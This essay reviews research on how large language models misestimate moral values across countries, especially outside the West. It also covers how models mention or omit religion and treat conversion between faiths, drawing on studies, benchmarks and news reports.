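*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, is the fullest test of models' estimates for the moral foundations. It uses MFQ-2 answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, according to the researchers' summary, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026). The researchers adjusted these answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*).

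They then asked several versions of GPT, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would rate the same 36 statements from 1 to 5. They repeated every question ten times and collected 103,680 responses, enough for six complete sets. They ran similar tests with Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. The GPT models named here date from 2022 to 2024, so models from 2026 may make larger or smaller errors.

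To measure the overall error for a country, the researchers used the Euclidean distance. If *m* is the model's estimate for a foundation and *h* is the average human score, then

*D* = √( Σ (*m* − *h*)² )

where the sum runs over the six foundations. The following scores are invented.

| Foundation | Country A, people | Country A, model | Country B, people | Country B, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
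| Care | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Equality | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Proportionality | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Loyalty | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Authority | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Sanctity | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

For country A, the squared errors are 0.16, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.16 and 0.01. They add up to 0.36, so *D* is 0.6. For country B, they are 0, 0.36, 0, 0.04, 0.04 and 1.00. They add up to 1.44, so *D* is 1.2. The model is twice as far off for B, mostly because of sanctity. Squaring removes the signs, so the original differences, but not *D*, show that the model overestimated how morally concerned people in A are and underestimated it for people in B.

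The models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, particularly for care and authority, and underestimated it in non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They underestimated concern for sanctity and equality in most countries, especially less Westernised ones. Their estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail says the models portray people in less WEIRD nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are".

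Here the models incorrectly estimated how much people care about sanctity, which is a different failing from the low weight that the models in Kirgis's study gave it.

To check whether the English wording explained the results, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. The researchers found the same pattern when they tested a second theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, with data from 63 countries in 29 languages. This theory divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, such as helping family, returning favours and being brave.

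Two features of the human data complicate the comparison. People took part online, so they may be better educated and more connected to the wider world than their compatriots. If such people care less about sanctity, the true national averages are higher than the measured ones, and the models underestimate sanctity by more than the comparison shows. People in some countries may also give high ratings more readily. Part of the models' error about moral concern would then be a failure to predict how people fill in questionnaires, and a questionnaire based on a different theory would have the same problem if it used the same kind of scale. Researchers could test this by subtracting each country's average across all the foundations from its score on each one, as they do with Schwartz's values. But a habit of giving high ratings can't explain why the models overestimate care and underestimate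 sanctity.

### High correlations and a regional gap

Other researchers have reported much better results. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi and colleagues had 20 models recall a country's norms on a topic such as divorce, reason about them and give a score from −1 (never acceptable) to 1 (always acceptable). Across 55 countries and 19 topics from the World Values Survey, the correlation between the models' scores and people's was 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for o1-mini, the lowest of the 20.

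These correlations are high partly because people everywhere condemn some things more than others. Suppose people in two countries both rate terrorism at −0.9 and cheating on taxes at −0.7, but rate divorce at 0.5 in one country and at −0.1 in the other. A model that gave the same ratings for both countries, −0.9, −0.7 and 0.2, would still have a correlation of 0.94 with people's ratings. A separate correlation across countries for each topic would show how well a model estimates cultural differences.

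Even by this generous measure, the models did worse outside the West, with an average correlation of 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the others. Some of the gap could be statistical, because where people condemn nearly all the behaviours on the list, their ratings vary little, and errors of the same size lower the correlation more. Mohammadi and colleagues also asked everything in English, which may have put some models at a disadvantage.

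For the best group of models, the average error was larger for political violence (0.41) than for homosexuality (0.31), sex before marriage (0.26) or drinking alcohol (0.17), so the errors were not concentrated on the body and sex. The results also depend heavily on the method. An earlier study, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), found almost no correlation (0.04) between Llama 3.3 70B's scores and the World Values Survey. *EvalMORAAL* found a correlation of 0.66 with a similar method, based on the probabilities the model gave to moral words.

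Examining models' internal representations avoids some of these difficulties. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how similarly models represent two countries internally with how similarly people in those countries answer the World Values Survey. Over 903 pairs of countries, the correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54. Geographical distance alone had a correlation of 0.25 with the survey, so the models captured shared values at least as well as distance did, and in some cases clearly better.

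### Why estimates are worse for some societies

Thin or one-sided training text is the most obvious cause of errors. Atari, one of Zewail's co-authors, told Dolan that models may estimate values more accurately in countries with a freer press, such as Sweden and the Netherlands. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) used models to predict survey answers for 2,420 groups, defined by traits such as age, education and income, across 59 countries. The models were more accurate for richer and technologically more advanced countries, whose people presumably write more of the text online.

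Wealth and press freedom also tend to go with WEIRD values, so this evidence is ambiguous. A model with no information about any country that always gave its default answer would be most accurate for countries that resemble the default. Experiments that supply the missing information give better evidence. Jian and colleagues found that adding it to the prompt often made predictions both more accurate and more even across countries. Prompts in the local language usually improved accuracy, though this depended on the model.

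Post-training may also contribute. Atari blames the patterns partly on the way developers make models "appropriate as chatbots", and the people who rate the models' replies are often Western. A model trained not to stereotype Muslims might also avoid predicting that most Moroccans admire people who remain virgins until marriage, which is one of the MFQ-2's sanctity statements, and so underestimate how much they value sanctity. Jian and colleagues found that preference training did not systematically improve accuracy or equality, so it evidently doesn't remove the bias, but the finding isn't evidence that preference training causes it.

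If Western raters were the main reason that models express Western values, models from Chinese companies should express them less. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested such models with the MFQ-2 and part of the World Values Survey, and concluded that they still express American values. This suggests that the cause is the training text, unless the Chinese developers also trained their models on the output of American ones.

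The third explanation is that models repeat the stereotypes of the people who wrote their training text. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the good traits of groups like their own and underestimate the same traits in other groups, a bias they call valence inaccuracy. Zewail and her colleagues expected models to do something similar with moral concern, and their results were consistent with this. Models have no group of their own to favour, but they may take on outsiders' view of Nigerians when outsiders wrote most of the descriptions they learn from. They adopt their sources' point of view in much the same way when they write warmly about an "us" to which they don't belong.

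### A lack of information or of experience

Münker suggests that models misjudge other cultures partly because they lack a body and the experiences that shape moral intuitions. If missing experience were the main problem, a model's estimates should be about equally poor for Sweden and Nigeria, since it has lived in neither. Abundant Swedish text might make up for the missing experience while Nigerian text is too scarce to do so, but then more text from Nigeria would solve the problem even without lived experience.

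The regional gap also appears in predictions about climate action, a subject that has little to do with disgust, holiness or belonging. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested predictions for 125 countries. Claude did best, with a correlation of 0.77, but its errors were smallest in Europe and largest in Asia. The researchers link this difference to how much information is available.

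People's stereotypes are also evidence against the explanation that models misjudge other cultures because they lack lived experience. A Canadian who has never been to Morocco has felt disgust, grown up in a family and perhaps prayed, but may still misjudge how much Moroccans care about sanctity. Human experience alone is therefore not enough to estimate a stranger's values well. Living in Morocco would help her, but it is also a way of getting information. Over the years she would hear thousands of remarks about clothes, food and respect for elders that nobody wrote down. A model lacks those remarks too, but it could learn from them if somebody transcribed them.

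Lack of information about particular countries explains the general underestimate of sanctity less well, since it appeared in most of the 48 countries. The models' overestimate of care may fit the idea that they lack experience of disgust, but their underestimate of equality doesn't, because agreeing that everyone should earn the same requires no disgust. The sanctity statements in the MFQ-2 are mainly about chastity, foul language, natural medicines and treating the body as a temple rather than disgust, and people discuss these subjects at length in sermons and advice columns. The models may instead have learned too much from people who value sanctity less. Someone who dislikes foul language, for example, probably spends less time on the forums that supply much of the models' English text.

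To separate the two explanations, researchers would need people to make the same estimates as the models. *Healthcare providers' perceptions of immigrant patients' values about sexual and reproductive rights* uses a suitable design, comparing what healthcare workers believe about immigrants' values with what immigrants report. For the MFQ-2, researchers could ask three groups to estimate the average Nigerian's answers: Nigerians, foreigners who have lived in Nigeria, and foreigners who have only read about it. If the readers made the same errors as the models and the former residents did not, living there would have taught the former residents something that the available text leaves out. Researchers could then test whether text can teach it too by giving the models long transcripts of everyday conversations in Lagos and Kano.

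## Religious reasons in models' moral advice

Describing a religion's teachings accurately, offering them as reasons without being asked, and reasoning from within the religion are separate abilities. For example, a model might correctly state how many Nigerians pray every day and still never suggest prayer to a Nigerian who asks it for advice.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to forgive her father, who left when she was nine and now wants to see her. If she asks what Judaism teaches about this, the chatbot can use its knowledge alone to reply that a wrongdoer has to seek forgiveness from the person he wronged, who shouldn't cruelly refuse a sincere apology. If she doesn't mention religion, the chatbot might suggest a therapist and a short first meeting, then bring up religion unasked by adding that a rabbi or priest could help too if she has a faith.

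If she says she is an observant Jew, the chatbot could start from her obligations. It would ask whether her father has admitted what he did, and how much the commandment to honour one's parents requires of a daughter he abandoned. It might conclude that she owes him a hearing, and its advice would change if he had never apologised. The chatbot would be reasoning from within Judaism because its advice depends on the teaching. An atheist who had studied Jewish law could write the same answer, though McDowell would doubt that an outsider could do so reliably in new cases.

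### How often models mention religion

The AllFaith Benchmark tests whether models bring up religion without being asked. The Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI published it in May 2026. The consortium's four universities are Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish), according to Religion News Service (2026). The idea for the project came from the Latter-day Saint church, according to Sinai and Synapses, which interviewed the lead researcher, David Wingate.

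Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, collected 343 questions that don't mention religion but to which it might be relevant, such as how to save a marriage after an affair. They took 205 from real conversations with ChatGPT and got the rest from religious organisations and university researchers. Then 1,125 Americans each rated ten questions for whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The final benchmark keeps the 150 questions where people's expectations and the models' answers differed most.

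The researchers put each question once to 27 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the answers. Any mention of a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader earned full credit. On average, the models mentioned religion in about 8% of their answers. The table gives the figures for three subjects from Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026). That article and other news reports refer to results for 14 models.

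| Subject | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

Models clearly don't bring up religion often, but these figures exaggerate how far they fall short, because they cover only the 150 questions, out of 343, with the largest mismatch. The survey also asked participants to imagine a conversation "between two ordinary people", who would often know whether the other goes to church, rather than one with a chatbot.

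People's ratings averaged about 3 ("maybe") across all the questions, and the paper's examples treat an average of 3 as an expectation. In one of these examples, GPT-5.4 answered "How old is the universe?" with about 13.8 billion years, and Wingate and colleagues fault it for leaving out creation narratives.

The scoring may have been stricter than the researchers intended. In another of their examples, a user feels he has made many mistakes in the past year. GPT-5.4 recommended apologies and a short rulebook for next year, and for serious cases suggested talking to a therapist, counsellor, "spiritual advisor" or mentor. Wingate and colleagues present this as an answer with no religion in it, although a spiritual advisor seems to count as a religious leader.

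The paper concludes that models treat religion as a subject for philosophy and seldom as a help in daily life, but it contradicts itself about grief. Its results section lists grief among the subjects where models mentioned religion most, while its discussion lists it among those where they mentioned it least.

The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026) points out that the study it covers had only American respondents and didn't examine how well models represent Hindu, Buddhist, Pagan or Indigenous traditions.

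Grok 4.20 mentioned religion far more than the other models. Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that companies train their models on much the same text, so he suspects the difference comes from post-training. He added that the Chinese models behaved a little more like Grok. Since all the models lack lived experience, that lack can't explain why they differ here or in the weight they give to loyalty.

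### Encouragement to convert

A second paper from the consortium, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models treat religions alike. A simulated user told 20 models that he had belonged to one religion all his life but now felt drawn to another, and asked for their thoughts. The test used 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism, which gives 182 possible moves from one to another. GPT-5.4 rated each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). In a check on 28 replies, its ratings were usually within a point of the average of six human raters.

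For each religion *r*, the researchers calculated

Δ = *J* − *L*

where *J* is the average rating of replies to people who want to join *r*, and *L* is the average for people who want to leave it. If replies about joining a religion average 4.6 and replies about leaving it average 4.0, Δ is 0.6 and the models favour that religion.

On average, the models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. All 20 favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, but they disagreed on most of the other affiliations. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 strongly disfavoured it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, and the rest tended to encourage it.

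Two groups can both have a negative Δ even when the models treat them quite differently. The models encouraged people to become atheists, but encouraged them more to stop being atheists. They discouraged people from joining Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged members to leave. When a Protestant was drawn to the group, GPT-5.4 listed strong community and moral discipline among its strengths, but warned about pressure to conform, limits on dissent and the shunning of former members. Someone who values conformity and loyalty more than self-direction might not see all of these as drawbacks.

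Israelsen and colleagues don't describe the unevenness as bias, because religions differ in what they demand and in how open they are to newcomers. Wingate does call it bias in his interview, arguing that one could list grievances against any religion. Both have a point. A friend who knew about the shunning would be wrong to keep quiet about it, but a model that raises such drawbacks only for an unpopular group treats that group unfairly.

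Wingate suspects that developers corrected early models' hostility to Jews and Muslims but did not do the same for Jehovah's Witnesses. The results fit this explanation. Israelsen and colleagues cite 2021 research in which 66% of GPT-3's continuations of a prompt about Muslims involved violence. In their own data, the models on average supported joining and leaving Islam about equally.

### The words "As a Christian"

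When a user names a religion, models' advice can include reasons from that religion. GPT-5.4's advice to the Protestant included comparing the Witnesses' teachings with Scripture and considering whether the movement encouraged "free conscience before God". A secular adviser would be unlikely to think of these Protestant reasons.

An opinion column in Blaze Media (2026) describes an experiment by Tim Hwang, who runs the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence, according to the Hudson Institute. Hwang began prompts with "As a Christian" and observed how this changed the model's internal activity. One part of the model became active in the same way whatever the task, from judging a lie to describing a sofa. This made religious words such as "God" and "prayer" more likely, along with absolute words such as "always" and "never". The columnist concludes that the model has learned holy phrases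 and a tone of certainty, but not mercy, humility or patient moral reasoning.

The column omits the model's name and the size of the effect, and its conclusion goes too far. A switch that works the same way for lies and sofas can't contain what Christians teach about lying, and may only mark the speaker as Christian. If the model represents that teaching, it must do so elsewhere, and the column doesn't mention a search for it.

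Mentioning Jesus when describing a sofa is still a bad sign, because a Christian wouldn't normally do so, and part of understanding a faith is knowing when it is irrelevant. But someone who asks for a description of a sofa "as a Christian" presumably wants something Christian in it, and a human actor might do the same.

The absolute words are harder to excuse, because Christian teaching often comes with qualifications. Many pastors would tell the woman to forgive her father but also that she need not let him back into her life. If the switch turned this into "always forgive", it would oversimplify the teaching, much as early models oversimplified American conservatism. A shortage of text would probably not be the reason, since Hwang estimates that the leading models were trained on enough Christian writing to fill about 15 English Wikipedias.

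Counting religious words can't distinguish an answer that oversimplifies a religion from one that represents it faithfully. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the faith-technology company Gloo that scores answers by Christian criteria. That comes closer to testing whether a model can reason from within Christianity, though Christians would disagree about some of the criteria.

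### Bias or restraint

John Paul Kimes, a priest and professor at Notre Dame, says in Church News' *Do AI models omit religion?* (2026) that excluding religious voices "impoverishes humanity". Wingate complains that models asked how to comfort a grieving colleague recommend friends, family and books, but no pastor, rabbi or imam. He and his co-authors argue that secularism is not necessarily neutral, and that a model that never mentions religion gradually erases it from public conversation.

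Others see the omission as tactful, because a chatbot with no information about a widow can't tell whether mentioning prayer would comfort or offend her. DZ Kalman, who interviewed Wingate, says the usual attitude in Silicon Valley is to leave religion out until users say which one is theirs. The Register's *LLMs Are Closer to Religion Than They Appear* objects that the study assumes chatbots should act as therapists, and adds that even a single denomination contains many viewpoints.

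Tact is a better reason for a model to leave out religious doctrine than to leave out clergy. Telling a widow that her husband is in heaven assumes that she believes in heaven, but suggesting a priest or rabbi she could talk to assumes no more than suggesting a therapist, and she can ignore either suggestion. Wingate and colleagues similarly propose that a model should mention religious help as one possibility or ask whether the user would like it. However, The Wild Hunt notes that the study did not test whether mentioning religion improves the advice.

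The omission may not be deliberate. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in Anthropic's constitution for Claude or in OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. They infer that the omission emerged from training and that nobody chose it. A general instruction to stay neutral on contested subjects could have the same effect without naming religion.

### What companies have asked religious leaders

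Anthropic has consulted religious thinkers most publicly. In late March 2026 it invited about 15 Catholic and Protestant clergy, academics and business people to its San Francisco headquarters for two days. The subjects included how Claude should console the grieving and whether an AI could be a "child of God", according to the Washington Post's account as summarised in *When the Algorithm Needs Absolution*, from the newsletter jdruckershow.

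Participants said in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* that the aim was to refine Claude's constitution. One of them, the ethicist Brian Patrick Green, understood that Anthropic can't write a rule for every case and wants to give the model a disposition towards good behaviour. In May, Anthropic said it had met people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Wingate's consortium has also given Anthropic feedback on the constitution, though he doesn't know whether it will lead to any changes.

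That same month, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican's launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. According to ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude*, the company probably gave the Church technical advice, and the encyclical criticises companies like Anthropic. According to an October 2026 Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion*, Meta, Google and Amazon have also met with the Vatican, and Microsoft has also sought out religious groups.

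None of this commits a company to a particular faith. Quartz reported that conservative guests at a lunch in Washington asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude's ethics were Christian, Aristotelian or Nietzschean, and that he said he wasn't sure. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views. But an average can be a view that nobody holds. For example, averaging the practices of Muslims who abstain from alcohol and Catholics who drink wine at Mass could produce advice to drink moderately, which reflects neither practice.

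In the Associated Press report, the anthropologist Webb Keane objects that companies looking to religion for moral principles treat it as a "rule book", an approach that suits scriptural religions, in practice mainly the Abrahamic ones. Training AI on such principles would favour those traditions and distort faiths whose followers don't see them primarily as systems of ethics. Scholars have long objected to separating religious principles from the messy ways believers live.

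His objection also applies to the AllFaith survey, which explained "religious ideas" to participants using the examples of God, moral laws and commandments. A family that leaves food at an ancestor's grave every spring may have no commandment to cite. A model trained to extract principles might summarise the custom as "respect your elders" and leave out the grave, the food and the particular ancestor. Models can misrepresent even an Abrahamic faith if they learn about it mainly from Western sources, as their poor estimates of moral values in the Middle East suggest.

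Some believers prefer to build their own systems. Brown (2026), in *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, describes hyder.ai, a chatbot based on Shia sources. Its founder thought that general models had information about Islam but lacked the context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately. The sociologist Christopher Helland asks who has the authority to decide what such a system teaches. Hyder.ai partly addresses this by identifying the scholarly position behind a ruling when scholars disagree, so that users who follow a different scholar can notice the difference.
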